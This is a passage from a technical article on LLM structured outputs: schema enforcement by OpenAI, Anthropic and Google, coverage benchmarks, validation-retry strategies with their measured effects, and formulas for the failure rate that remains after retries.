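Fixed text can speed up generation. After the date, the field name `"currency"` is the only possible continuation, so the software can insert it without running the model, as the open-source library Guidance does. On five sets of schemas with Llama 3.1 8B, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 6 to 9 milliseconds per output token with Guidance, compared with 15 to 17 for the model alone. Two other open-source tools, llama.cpp and Outlines, inserted no text this way and took 27 to 47 milliseconds.

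Nesting is easy to enforce up to a fixed depth but harder when a schema refers to itself, for example when an invoice line may contain further invoice lines. Every opening bracket needs a closing one, and an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot count brackets without limit. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives this as the reason for compiling schemas into context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves and so describe brackets at any depth. OpenAI's API took under ten seconds to compile a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one, then reused the stored result.

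Enforcing a length limit requires counting, so a 400-character limit needs a separate state for every number of characters written so far. This is manageable for one field, but the states multiply when the same field also has to match a pattern. Optional fields also add states, and Anthropic estimates that each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space.

A rule that list items must be unique needs a much larger automaton. If each invoice line carried one of 20 cost codes and no code could appear twice, the automaton would need to distinguish all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of codes already used. If the items are free text, the number of sets has no limit. None of the six systems that Geng and colleagues examined in late 2024 supported `uniqueItems`, the JSON Schema keyword for this rule, or `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one of several sub-schemas. The lack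 of `oneOf` matters more in practice, since 1,437 of about 10,200 real schemas used it and only 117 used `uniqueItems`.

The rule about the invoice's total is out of reach altogether, because JSON Schema cannot state it and the compiler therefore never receives it.

### What the providers promise

OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in its API on 6 August 2024. Its earlier JSON mode had guaranteed only that an output would parse. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a new version of GPT-4o scored 100% with enforcement, while an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored under 40% without it. Enforcement accounts for only part of that gap, because OpenAI had also trained the new GPT-4o on complicated schemas. Training alone brought it to 93%, and enforcement added the last seven points.

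Anthropic followed with a public beta on 14 November 2025 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). It made the feature generally available on 4 February 2026 and added support for more complex schemas.

In its *Structured outputs* guide, OpenAI currently promises that the model will always follow the supplied schema, so developers need not validate or retry badly formatted replies. Anthropic, in its own *Structured outputs* page, promises valid JSON with no retries for schema violations. Google describes Gemini's results as predictable and type-safe in its equivalent page, although its Python and JavaScript examples still pass each reply through a validation library.

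OpenAI and Anthropic both list refusals and truncation as cases where the output may not match the schema. If a model declines a request on safety grounds, it returns a refusal instead of the record. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate `refusal` field. Anthropic returns it with HTTP status 200 and marks it only in the stop reason, so a program that checks only the status will try to parse the refusal as a record. If the output reaches its token limit, generation stops and the text may end halfway through a line item. Anthropic advises retrying with a higher limit. A program can detect truncation before parsing by checking the stop reason. Without that check, the retry loop might send the model an error about invalid JSON when the actual problem was the token limit.

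Anthropic also notes an exception for values from a closed list, whose capitalisation the API does not guarantee. If an invoice schema had a category "Office supplies", the model could return "Office Supplies" with no error and a normal stop reason. A strict validator would then reject it. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing such values.

The remaining exceptions concern the schema itself. To work with either provider, the invoice schema from the first section only needs `"additionalProperties": false` added to both of its objects, the invoice and the line item. This setting forbids fields that the schema doesn't list. The providers differ in how they handle stricter or larger schemas.

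| Rule in the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Yes | Yes, if simple |
| Maximum length of a text | Not among the listed rules | No |
| Minimum or maximum of a number | Yes | No |
| Number of items in a list | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| A schema that refers to itself | Yes | No |
| Optional fields | No, but a field may be null | Up to 24 |
| Other size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 list values | 16 fields with alternative types, a cap on grammar size, 180 seconds to compile |

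An unsupported schema rule produces an error before the model writes anything. Neither a validation retry nor a network retry helps, because the same schema will fail again. The developer has to change the schema or turn off enforcement for that request.

Most of Anthropic's client libraries work around this by removing the unsupported rules from the schema, writing them into the field descriptions as text, and sending the simplified version. If the library validates responses, it then checks the reply against the original schema. A 40-character limit on `description` thus becomes a request that the model can fail to follow. Anthropic's enforcement would therefore not have prevented the overlong texts that caused most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures in Verma's experiments, and the retry loop would still have had to catch them.

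Google supports a different set of rules. *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* lists additions that include numeric limits, alternatives, and schemas that refer to themselves. Google's size limits are vaguer. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer quotes Google's warning that the API "may reject very large or deeply nested schemas" and complains that finding the threshold takes trial and error. The developer's schema worked with models from OpenAI and xAI.

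### Accepting a schema and enforcing it

A system can reject a schema, or accept it and then enforce it badly. Geng and colleagues separate these with three measures:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a system accepts without an error or a crash.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the system's output turns out to be schema-valid.
- The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, so it measures how reliable the system is on schemas it has accepted.

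If a system accepts 80 of 100 schemas and produces valid outputs for 72 of those 80, its declared coverage is 0.80, its empirical coverage is 0.72, and its compliance rate is 0.90.

The benchmark contains 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub, configuration files for Kubernetes (a system for running software on many machines) and a set of function descriptions for LLMs. Four open-source systems ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and produced one output per schema. Each had 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate the output, and a timeout counted as a failure. OpenAI and Gemini ran with their own models, so their empirical coverage isn't directly comparable. Each table cell gives declared coverage, empirical coverage and compliance rate.

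| System | Function descriptions | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Guidance | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.60 / 0.41 / 0.69 |
| llama.cpp | 0.98 / 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.61 / 0.39 / 0.63 |
| XGrammar | 1.00 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 0.52 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.28 / 0.41 |
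| Outlines | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.03 / 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.89 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.92 | 0.09 / 0.09 / 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.86 / 0.86 / 1.00 | Under 1% accepted | Under 1% accepted |

On simple function descriptions, enforcement adds little because even a very small model mostly gets the format right. On the largest GitHub schemas tested, Guidance raised the share of schemas with a valid output from 13% to 41%, which still leaves more than half without one. Outlines did worse than the unaided model on both GitHub sets, mainly because it ran out of time. Some features it supports, such as limits on the length of a list, could take it between 40 seconds and ten minutes to process.

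OpenAI's compliance rate of 1.00 on the largest schemas covers only the 9% that the API accepted. The commercial systems rejected most schemas and handled the rest almost without error. These figures are out of date for these services. In late 2024, OpenAI did not support text patterns or numeric limits and Google did not support numeric limits, but both have since added support for rules they lacked. The open-source versions tested also date from November and December 2024.

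Empirical coverage can miss gaps in a mask, because with one output per schema a gap shows up only if the model happens to write something invalid there. Geng and colleagues therefore also tested the open-source systems' masks directly. They used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid documents, and checked token by token whether the mask allowed each document. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid document in 38 of the 43 test categories, and Guidance did so in one. Guidance rejected at least one schema at compile time in 25 categories, and XGrammar did so in three.

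Guidance's compile-time errors are easier for a developer with a validation loop to handle than gaps in the mask, because they usually appear the first time someone tries the schema. A gap in the mask lets invalid records through in production at an unknown rate, so the developer still needs the validator that constrained decoding was meant to make unnecessary.

### When enforcement lowers the number of valid outputs

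Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 extractions from ExtractBench, the set of 35 PDF documents described in the previous section, with the providers' schema enforcement switched on. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77.

Most of that drop comes from the résumé schema. In prompt-only mode, 26 of 42 résumé outputs were valid. With enforcement, every provider rejected the schema, so the count fell to zero. Outside the résumés, the number of valid outputs barely changed, from 81 to 77 of 168.

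That small net change combines larger gains and losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 15 and 12 valid outputs to 5 each, all on sports results, because Anthropic's API rejected schemas that were too complex. On research papers, GPT-5 went from no valid output in prompt-only mode to 32% of fields correct with enforcement, and GPT-5.2 rose from 6% to 51%. An invalid output scores zero on this measure, so much of the gain probably comes from more outputs being valid. Every model still failed to produce valid output for the 369-field company filings schema.

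Ferguson and colleagues had expected enforcement to eliminate stray commas and truncated outputs, which together made up 39% of the failures in prompt-only mode. A mask prevents stray commas but not truncation, because generation stops at the token limit even if the grammar requires more output. They suggest that enforcement could make truncation more likely, because a model running short of tokens can no longer skip required fields. They also suggest that checking a large grammar at each token might reduce the model's capacity to attend to the document. The experiment tested neither idea, and rejected schemas alone explain most of the lost outputs.

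### Real schemas, and a rejection rate that was too high

The schemas in ExtractBench are few and deliberately difficult. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) instead uses schemas that developers wrote for their own work. Its dataset holds 93,695 requests recorded by ScrapeGraphAI, an open-source library that extracts data from web pages. The researchers ran requests from a test portion of 2,761 through the providers' structured-output modes, using GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a provider rejected a request, their script resent it in JSON mode, without schema enforcement.

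Claude completed 2,760 of the calls, and 1,704 of them (62%) ended up in plain JSON mode. Brach and colleagues attribute 245 of these to the API rejecting the schema, correcting an earlier report of the run that gave 62% as the rejection rate. The other 1,459 failed because the script exceeded the provider's limit of 20 new grammar compilations per minute, running 16 calls at once with a different schema in nearly every one. Those calls don't show whether the API would have accepted their schemas.

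An invoice program that sends one schema all day would rarely reach the rate limit, because Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

The 245 rejections had four causes:

| Cause | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Schema too large, or too slow to compile | 132 |
| Unsupported form of `additionalProperties` | 89 |
| Other unsupported keywords | 14 |
| Defective schema from the user | 10 |

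A developer could often fix the second cause by listing every field by name. The largest cause is harder to fix, because doing so means cutting down the schema or splitting the extraction over several calls.

The 245 rejections are 8.9% of all completed calls and 18.8% of the 1,301 calls in which the API either accepted or rejected the schema. The higher figure probably overstates the problem, because simple schemas are under-represented among those 1,301 calls. Over half of the calls with the simplest schemas hit the rate limit, but none of the 32 calls with the most complex schemas did, perhaps because the API rejected those before trying to compile them.

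Whichever denominator one prefers, the risk depends heavily on the schema. Brach and colleagues gave each schema a complexity score based on its size and structure:

| Complexity score | Calls with a verdict | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 221 | 4.5% |
| 50–100 | 387 | 4.1% |
| 100–200 | 400 | 8.0% |
| 200–500 | 186 | 46% |
| 500–1,000 | 75 | 96% |
| Over 1,000 | 32 | 91% |

Of the 1,056 outputs that Claude wrote under a schema the API had accepted and enforced, 99.9% were valid. Calls that fell back to plain JSON mode were valid about 97% of the time, a figure inferred from the overall rate of 98.3%. So for most of these schemas, falling back to an unenforced call and a validator only slightly lowers the share of valid outputs.

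GPT-5.6 Terra used the fallback on only three calls, yet 1.2% of its outputs broke the schema, and 16% did among the most complex schemas. These failures are not evidence against OpenAI's guarantee, because Brach and colleagues ran both models with `strict` set to false, and OpenAI promises a match only when it is true. A developer who passes a schema to the API but forgets to set `strict` to true gets a model that usually follows the schema, so they may not notice the mistake for some time.

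## Which failures a retry repairs

When a validator rejects a record, the program can send the same request again (a plain resend) or send it with the rejected record and the error message added (an error-feedback retry). It can also correct the record with ordinary code (code repair) or ask the model for only the failing field. These methods differ in what the model receives, and so in which failures they can repair.

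### Four responses to one wrong currency

Suppose the model has returned the invoice record with every field right except the currency, which reads "Euro". A plain resend repeats the original request word for word:

```
Extract the invoice below as a single JSON object that matches the schema.
Return only the JSON.
Schema: ...
Invoice: ...
```

The model starts over with no trace of the failed attempt, so any improvement comes from chance.

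An error-feedback retry contains the same text, then the rejected record, then a message about the error. With the opening words of Verma's retry message and the error that Pydantic raises for a closed list, the message reads:

```
Your JSON failed validation with these errors:
1 validation error for Invoice
currency
  Input should be 'EUR', 'GBP' or 'USD'
  [type=literal_error, input_value='Euro', input_type=str]
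```

The model then writes the whole record again, and it may change fields that were already right.

Code repair sends the model nothing. The program looks the value up in a table of known variants and validates the result:

```python
KNOWN = {"euro": "EUR", "euros": "EUR", "€": "EUR", "pound sterling": "GBP"}
value = record["currency"].strip().lower()
record["currency"] = KNOWN.get(value, record["currency"])
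validate(record, schema)
```

Correcting variants in code with a lookup table takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time, but it only covers variants that a developer has thought of. Ambiguous variants should stay out of the table. For example, "dollars" could be Canadian or Australian, so mapping it to USD would be a guess. Many programs combine code repair with retries. The pipeline in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (2026) corrects minor violations, such as invalid IDs, in code. It reserves its single retry, which includes an error report, for major violations such as incomplete JSON.

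A request for the failing field alone might look like this:

```
The field "currency" in an invoice record has the value "Euro".
Permitted values: EUR, GBP, USD.
Invoice: ...
Return only a JSON Patch that corrects this field.
```

The expected reply is one line:

```json
[{"op": "replace", "path": "/currency", "value": "EUR"}]
```

JSON Patch is a standard format for edits to a JSON document. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) explains that a patch is an ordered list of operations, each with a type (replace, add or remove), a path to the element and, where needed, a new value. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (2026) describes a system that asks models only for such patches and gives each step a list of the paths it may write to. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) applies a similar idea to configuration files. The model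 names a field and a new value, and code replaces only the old value's characters in the file. If the field doesn't exist, or the code can't determine which of several matches is correct, it rejects the edit.

The patch cannot change other fields if the program rejects operations on any other path. It is also short, which helps with records as long as the research papers in ExtractBench, where a complete rewrite would be another 25,000 tokens that could contain errors. But the method needs a record that parses, because a path has no meaning in broken JSON. It can also leave related fields out of date. If the model corrects the delivery amount, the total may have to change too. *What Else Needs Fixing?* is about this problem of carrying a change through to other parts of a document.

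| Response | What the model receives | What it writes | Unsuitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resend | The original request | A new record | The same request keeps giving the same output |
| Error-feedback retry | The request, the rejected record and the error | A new record | The error message leaves out the real problem |
| Code repair | Nothing | Nothing | The right value is uncertain |
| Failing field only | The field, the rule and the source | One value | The record doesn't parse, or fields depend on each other |

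### Resending at temperature zero

A plain resend relies on randomness, and temperature controls how much of it there is. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* at temperature 1, the probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ₜₑₘₚ(*t*) = *p*(*t*)^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*(*u*)^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *u*. Lower temperatures favour the token that was already the most likely. Suppose that at the currency field the model gives `Euro` a probability of 0.6 and `EUR` 0.4, and that it gets everything else right:

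| Temperature | Chance that one resend gives EUR | Chance that at least one of three does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 31% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. Repeating the same request gives the same probabilities, and therefore the same token, at every step, so the retry returns the same record. Hosted models can still vary a little at this setting, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests and a tiny difference can decide a near tie, but this variation is a poor basis for a retry.

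In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a study of code generation, Yuvraj Verma (2026; not the Verma of the nine-model study) found that small models at temperature zero returned byte-identical programs on every resend. The experiment used a temperature of 0.8 instead. The pipeline in *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) sends an identical prompt up to three times when a record fails its Pydantic schema. According to its documentation, these retries protect only against network faults when decoding is deterministic.

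An error-feedback retry avoids the problem because it changes the request. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, ran three open-weight models at temperature zero on 320 invented clinical cases. The models had to return records with standard diagnosis codes, procedure codes and dosage terms. The validator rejected 106 of 960 first outputs. Each retry prompt contained the case, the rejected output, the errors and the schema. The loop repaired 96 of the 106 within three retries.

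About half of those failures were values outside a closed list, the same kind as "Euro". Models wrote BD, the international abbreviation for twice a day, where the schema required the American BID, or lower-case `qd` for QD. Most of the rest didn't match a required pattern, such as `CPT_74140` in place of the bare code `74140`. A lookup table or a line of code could have fixed many of these without another model call.

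### What the loop repaired in Verma's study

The validator in Verma's nine-model study rejected 704 first attempts, and a later attempt repaired 679 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 475 of the rejections and for 24 of the 25 that were never repaired. The other eight models repaired 228 of their 229 rejected first attempts. Of the 973 runs, 948 finished.

Retries repaired some kinds of failure that look serious. GPT-4o returned the schema instead of data on 29 first attempts, and all 29 calls later produced a valid record. All eight values outside a closed list came from models that finished every run, so errors of this kind, such as "Euro", seem easy to repair, though eight cases are few. "Repaired" means only that the record passed the schema. Verma didn't check whether its contents were correct.

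Haiku wrapped all 475 of its first attempts in markdown fences, so none validated. After one error message, 240 second attempts passed, 165 still had a fence, and 70 failed without one. No later attempt had a fence. By the end of the loop, 451 calls had a valid record. The other 24 used up all their retries, and each had a text that was too long in its final attempt.

### An error hidden behind another

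For all 24 calls, Verma stripped the fence from the first attempt and found that the same field was already over its length limit. It stayed over the limit on every later attempt. The model received the length error late because of the order in which the loop ran its checks.

On the invoice, suppose the schema limits `description` to 40 characters and the model writes "Copier paper, A4, 80 gsm, white, five boxes of 2,500 sheets", all inside a markdown fence. The parser stops at the first backtick and reports invalid JSON. The schema check, which would have found the long description, never runs. In 23 of the 24 calls, events then followed this course:

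| Attempt | Output | Error message sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fenced, description too long | Invalid JSON |
| 2 | Fenced, description too long | Invalid JSON |
| 3 | No fence, description too long | Description exceeds its maximum length |
| 4 | No fence, description too long | None, because the retries have run out |

Only the last of the model's three retries followed a message about the real problem. In the remaining call, the fence disappeared one attempt earlier, so the model received the length error twice and still failed.

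Of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, 354 (32.2%) reported only a parsing error although the record inside the fence also broke the schema. Haiku's outputs prompted 350 of these messages, and 328 omitted a length violation. The messages came from 218 calls, most of which recovered anyway.

Verma proposes stripping the fence first, then validating the contents and building the error message from that result. If the record is valid, the program can accept it without another call. This alone would have raised the share of valid first attempts across the nine models from 75.7% to 85.8%. If the record is invalid, the first error message would be about the record. For the 23 calls in the table, that means three messages about length instead of one.

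Verma did not run this version of the loop, so its effect on the remaining failures is unknown. It may not help, because Haiku's prompt already included the schema with the length limits. Stating a rule in the error message doesn't guarantee compliance either. The one unfinished GPT-4o mini run broke an identifier pattern on three attempts in a row, although the error messages stated the pattern. Still, the change takes a few lines of code and removes an accurate but useless error message.

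### Feedback, or just another attempt

It is tempting to credit the error message for all these repairs. Verma's data can't show that, because every retry included the error and none went without it. Some of the repaired calls might have succeeded on a plain resend. (Haiku ran at temperature zero, where a plain resend would have changed little, but five of the nine models ran at their providers' default settings.)

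Contrary to the usual view, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Failing to Explore* that silent retries worked better than retries that explained the error, because models that saw their error often repeated the invalid move. They tested models on search games in which each move was a JSON object, with the structure enforced during generation. Models still sometimes broke a rule of the game, for example by asking about a part of a tree they could not yet reach. The program first retried silently, up to 20 times per game, and then sent an explanation of the error for up to five more attempts.

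That is one remark in an appendix, without figures. The order of the retries also favours the silent ones, because the program sent error messages only in the hardest cases, which silent retries had failed to fix.

Yuvraj Verma's study properly tests the same question on 378 short programming tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts. The retry prompt had four versions. The first was the original prompt alone. The second added the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong, which served as a placebo because it looked like feedback but gave no details about the failure. The other two added the real test results, one of them with an instruction to diagnose the failure first. The table gives the share of tasks solved by three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, where 1.5B means 1.5 billion parameters.

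| Added to the original prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program, notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program, test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test results, diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The plain resend clearly performed best with the two smaller models and tied with the largest. Adding test results gave no measurable improvement over the placebo. Compared with no retry, however, the version with test results appears to gain 12.2 points at 1.5B, and most demonstrations of error feedback rely on this comparison.

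Yuvraj Verma attributes the loss to copying. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of plain resends. The loss was greatest for the weakest models, whose first attempts were the worst starting points. DeepSeek-Coder, a second family of models, showed the same pattern. In even smaller models, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found some benefit from task-specific feedback but no robust gain over plain resends.

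Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested the effects of the failed attempt and the error message separately. They used mathematical proofs in Lean, whose compiler accepts or rejects a proof much as a validator accepts or rejects a record. For each problem, each model started from a proof that had already failed and had four tries under each condition.

| The retry contained | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
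|---|---|---|
| An instruction to produce a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The compiler's error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| The failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and an error from another problem | 27 | 12 |

Neither Qwen nor DeepSeek-Prover did better with any kind of feedback than with a fresh attempt. Seeing the failed proof hurt Qwen's performance, and only the correct error message offset that harm. The error message made no difference for DeepSeek-Prover. Feedback also uses more input tokens. In a longer experiment with up to 64 attempts, where the failed attempts and errors accumulated in the prompt, an average Qwen attempt used about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh one.

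More capable models may use feedback better. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on short programs and concluded that repair becomes more effective relative to resending as models improve. However, the two methods also differed in temperature, since the repair attempts ran at temperature zero, where resending would be pointless.

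These comparisons used games, programs and proofs, so it is uncertain how far they apply to an invoice. Copying a failed program may preserve the wrong idea behind it, but when a record's only error is the currency "Euro", the developer wants the model to copy the rest. Li and Li's results give some support to this distinction. Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used the syntax of an older version of Lean, which is effectively a formatting error. Qwen solved 25 of these when given the failed proof and its error, compared with 8 when given the failed proof alone. But it solved 21 when told only that an earlier attempt had failed, so even here the advantage over starting again was small.

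Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, compared detailed schema errors with plainer ones on function calls, which are much closer to the invoice. The only model they tested, with half a billion parameters, completed no task under any condition, so the experiment can't show whether detailed errors help more.

On this evidence, a loop that only adds feedback is risky. A reasonable compromise is to start with an error-feedback retry and, if the same error comes back, to drop the failed record from the request. The next request can still state the broken rule, as in Li and Li's third condition. With DeepSeek-Prover, that condition did far better than the one that included the failed proof, and with Qwen the two did equally well. The new request should run above temperature zero if the model allows it.

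### What a useful error message contains

The wording of the message matters as well. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two models plan moves in 50 text-based games, with four calls per game. When a move was impossible, the retry prompt included the rejected plan and one of four messages. Translated to the invoice, the messages and the numbers of games won are:

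| Message | Invoice equivalent | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare error | "The currency is not valid" | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected value | "`currency` contains 'Euro'" | 18 | 9 |
| Location, value and permitted values, in prose | "`currency` contains 'Euro'; expected EUR, GBP or USD" | 35 | 29 |
| The same, as a JSON record | The same facts in named fields | 36 | 29 |

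Nearly all the gain came from listing the permitted values. Giving the same facts as JSON instead of prose won one more game with Qwen and none with Llama, a difference small enough to be chance. In a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight won neither model any more games with the bare error. Listing the values may help less with an invoice, because the permitted currencies are already in the prompt, while the list of possible moves was new to the model.

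Pydantic's standard error for a closed list includes the permitted values. Error messages for hand-written rules need similar detail. For example, "Total differs from the sum of the line items" is more useful if it also gives the two figures, 551.00 and 515.00.

It can also help to tell the model not to repeat the rejected value. The mobile application in *Less Is More* (2026) uses a small model on the phone to generate words of a set length. The model often repeated a word when told only that it had been rejected. The developers added the reason ("word has 7 letters but we asked for 5") and a list of rejected words to avoid. They report better results than with blind retries but give no figures.

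Some failures persist even when the retry prompt explains how to fix them. In *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026), two models with 8 billion parameters had to write code changes in a strict format. The retry prompts quoted the failed output and gave specific advice, such as using real line numbers, but every retry failed. In 26 of 30 cases, the model had produced nothing resembling the format, so there was little to correct.

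### When the model reviews its own output

A validator's message identifies a specific error, such as a wrong currency. A model asked only to "check your answer and correct any mistakes" has to work out whether anything is wrong, and it may change a correct date.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information. Verma cites this result to explain why validation loops are different, since a Pydantic error comes from outside the model and names the field that failed and the rule it broke. Later work has largely kept this distinction. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) still describes LLMs as struggling to correct themselves without external feedback, and Li and Li cite studies in which models corrected more errors when shown where the errors were.

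The kind of outside information matters too. In Arimbur's tests, models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The message for an undefined name points to the fault, while the message for a wrong answer shows only that the result is wrong. Among schema errors, "Euro" is like the undefined name, and a total that doesn't match its line items is like the wrong answer, because any of the amounts might be wrong.

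Asking the model to reason about a known error has given mixed results. Arimbur gained up to 5.5 points by having a 70-billion-parameter model reason step by step before the repair. In Yuvraj Verma's study, asking for a diagnosis reduced copying, but the smallest model did 6.1 points worse than with a plain resend, and the largest matched the resend but wrote 2.5 times as many tokens. In both studies the model had real test results to reason from.

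### Matching the response to the cause

The program should find the cause of a failure before it retries. Providers report truncation and refusals in the stop reason, except that OpenAI may report a refusal in a separate field, so the program can check for both before parsing. A truncated record needs a higher output limit or a smaller task, because repeating the request with an error about a missing bracket doesn't change the limit. After a refusal, an error message about invalid JSON doesn't address the cause. Resending the request may occasionally get a different answer, but the dependable options are to change the request or pass the document to a person.

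Code can often safely fix a value of the wrong type. The string "515.00" can only mean one number, so code can convert it. But "1.234" could mean a little over one or more than a thousand, depending on the country's number format, so the program should ask the model again and include the source text in the prompt.

Retries can't produce a record that is both valid and accurate when the schema requires information that the source lacks. If an invoice has no date and the schema requires one, every accurate record fails validation. Only a record with an invented date can pass, and each retry gives the model another chance to invent one. The schema needs a way to indicate that the date is missing, for example by permitting null.

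A schema can also contradict itself. Suppose one rule limits the currency to EUR, GBP and USD, and another, copied from a different field, requires at least five characters. No record can satisfy both, so every invoice will use all its retries and still fail. Developers can catch this before launch by writing one correct record by hand and running it through the validator.

| Cause | Best response | Can a retry cure it? |
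|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | Strip it in code, then validate the contents | Yes, but code is cheaper |
| Wrong type | Convert in code if only one reading is possible, otherwise error-feedback retry | Yes |
| Value outside a list | Lookup table, then error-feedback retry with the permitted values | Usually |
| Text too long | Error-feedback retry that names the limit, and a check that the limit is necessary | Often |
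| Truncation | Higher output limit, or several smaller requests | Only if the limit or the task changes |
| Refusal | Changed request, or a person | Not reliably |
| Information absent from the source | Schema that permits a missing value | **No** |
| Contradictory schema | Corrected schema | **No** |

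## How many failures remain when the retries run out

Suppose the validator rejects 20% of first replies to the invoice request. The usual estimate of how many requests still fail after retries treats every attempt as a fresh draw with the same chance of failure. If that chance is *f* and the loop allows *K* retries, a request fails only when all *K* + 1 attempts fail, so the residual failure rate is

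*R*(*K*) = *f*^(*K* + 1)

With *f* at 0.2 and three retries, the formula gives 0.0016, or one invoice in 625. It assumes that every request is equally hard and that a retry fails as often as a first attempt. In practice, differences between requests leave more failures than the formula predicts, and useful error messages can leave fewer.

### The formula and 960 clinical cases

In Shen's clinical study, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B each wrote records for the same 320 cases. Shen counted the failures left after each of up to three error-feedback retries.

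Of the 960 first attempts, 106 failed. After one retry, 29 cases still failed. After two retries, 10 still failed, and a third retry fixed none of them.

The first-attempt failure rate was 106/960, or 11.0%. Raising that to the fourth power and multiplying by 960 predicts 0.14 remaining failures, or about one in a study seven times as large. Shen ended with about 70 times the predicted number.

One could instead assume that each retry repairs the same share of the remaining failures. The first retry repaired 77 of 106, or 73%. At that rate, about 8 failures would remain after two retries and 2 after three. This estimate is much closer, but it doesn't explain why the last retry repaired none of the 10 failures left. If each had a 73% chance of repair, all 10 would fail again about twice in a million tries.

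### Cases that no retry can repair

One of the ten remaining failures was a dose in mg/kg/hour. The schema accepted only mg, ml, g, mcg and units, so the model could have passed validation only by recording the dose in the wrong unit.

The loop can also make a failure permanent. Shen's retry prompts included the latest attempt but no earlier ones, and the models ran at temperature zero. If a model returns the same record twice in a row under these conditions, the next prompt is identical to the last one, and every further retry produces the same output. A program can detect this by comparing each output with the previous one, and then either stop or change the request.

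Other failures persist because the error message lacks the information the model needs. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) tested models on configuration files that describe servers and networks. After the retries, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still had 69 failures, 27 of which came from settings it had made up. The error message marked these settings as unexpected but did not give the correct name.

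To allow for such cases, let *u* be the share of requests that can never pass and *r* the chance that a repairable failure survives one retry. The residual rate is then

*R*(*K*) = *u* + (*f* − *u*) *r*^*K*

The second term shrinks with each retry, but *u* does not. If all ten of Shen's remaining cases were unrepairable, 96 of the 106 first failures were repairable. Nineteen of those still failed after the first retry, so *r* is 19/96, or about 0.20. The formula then gives 13.8 failures after two retries and 10.7 after three, compared with the 10 and 10 that Shen counted.

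### Cases that are only difficult

Requests rarely divide so neatly into repairable and unrepairable. Some invoices are clean, some have a smudged date, and a few are almost illegible. Suppose half of the invoices always succeed and the other half fail 40% of the time. The average failure rate is still 20%, but after three retries 1.28% of invoices remain, eight times the 0.16% that the usual formula gives. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula always understates the residual when attempts at the same request are independent but requests differ in difficulty.

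To calculate the residual, let *s* be a request's chance of success on one attempt, and let *p*(*s*) describe how *s* varies across requests. A request with success chance *s* fails *K* + 1 times with probability (1 − *s*)^(*K* + 1), and averaging over all requests gives

*R*(*K*) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *s*)^(*K* + 1) *p*(*s*) d*s*

A convenient choice for *p* is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to *s*^(α − 1) (1 − *s*)^(β − 1). Multiplying by (1 − *s*)^(*K* + 1) only raises the second exponent, so the result is another Beta curve and the integral has an exact solution:

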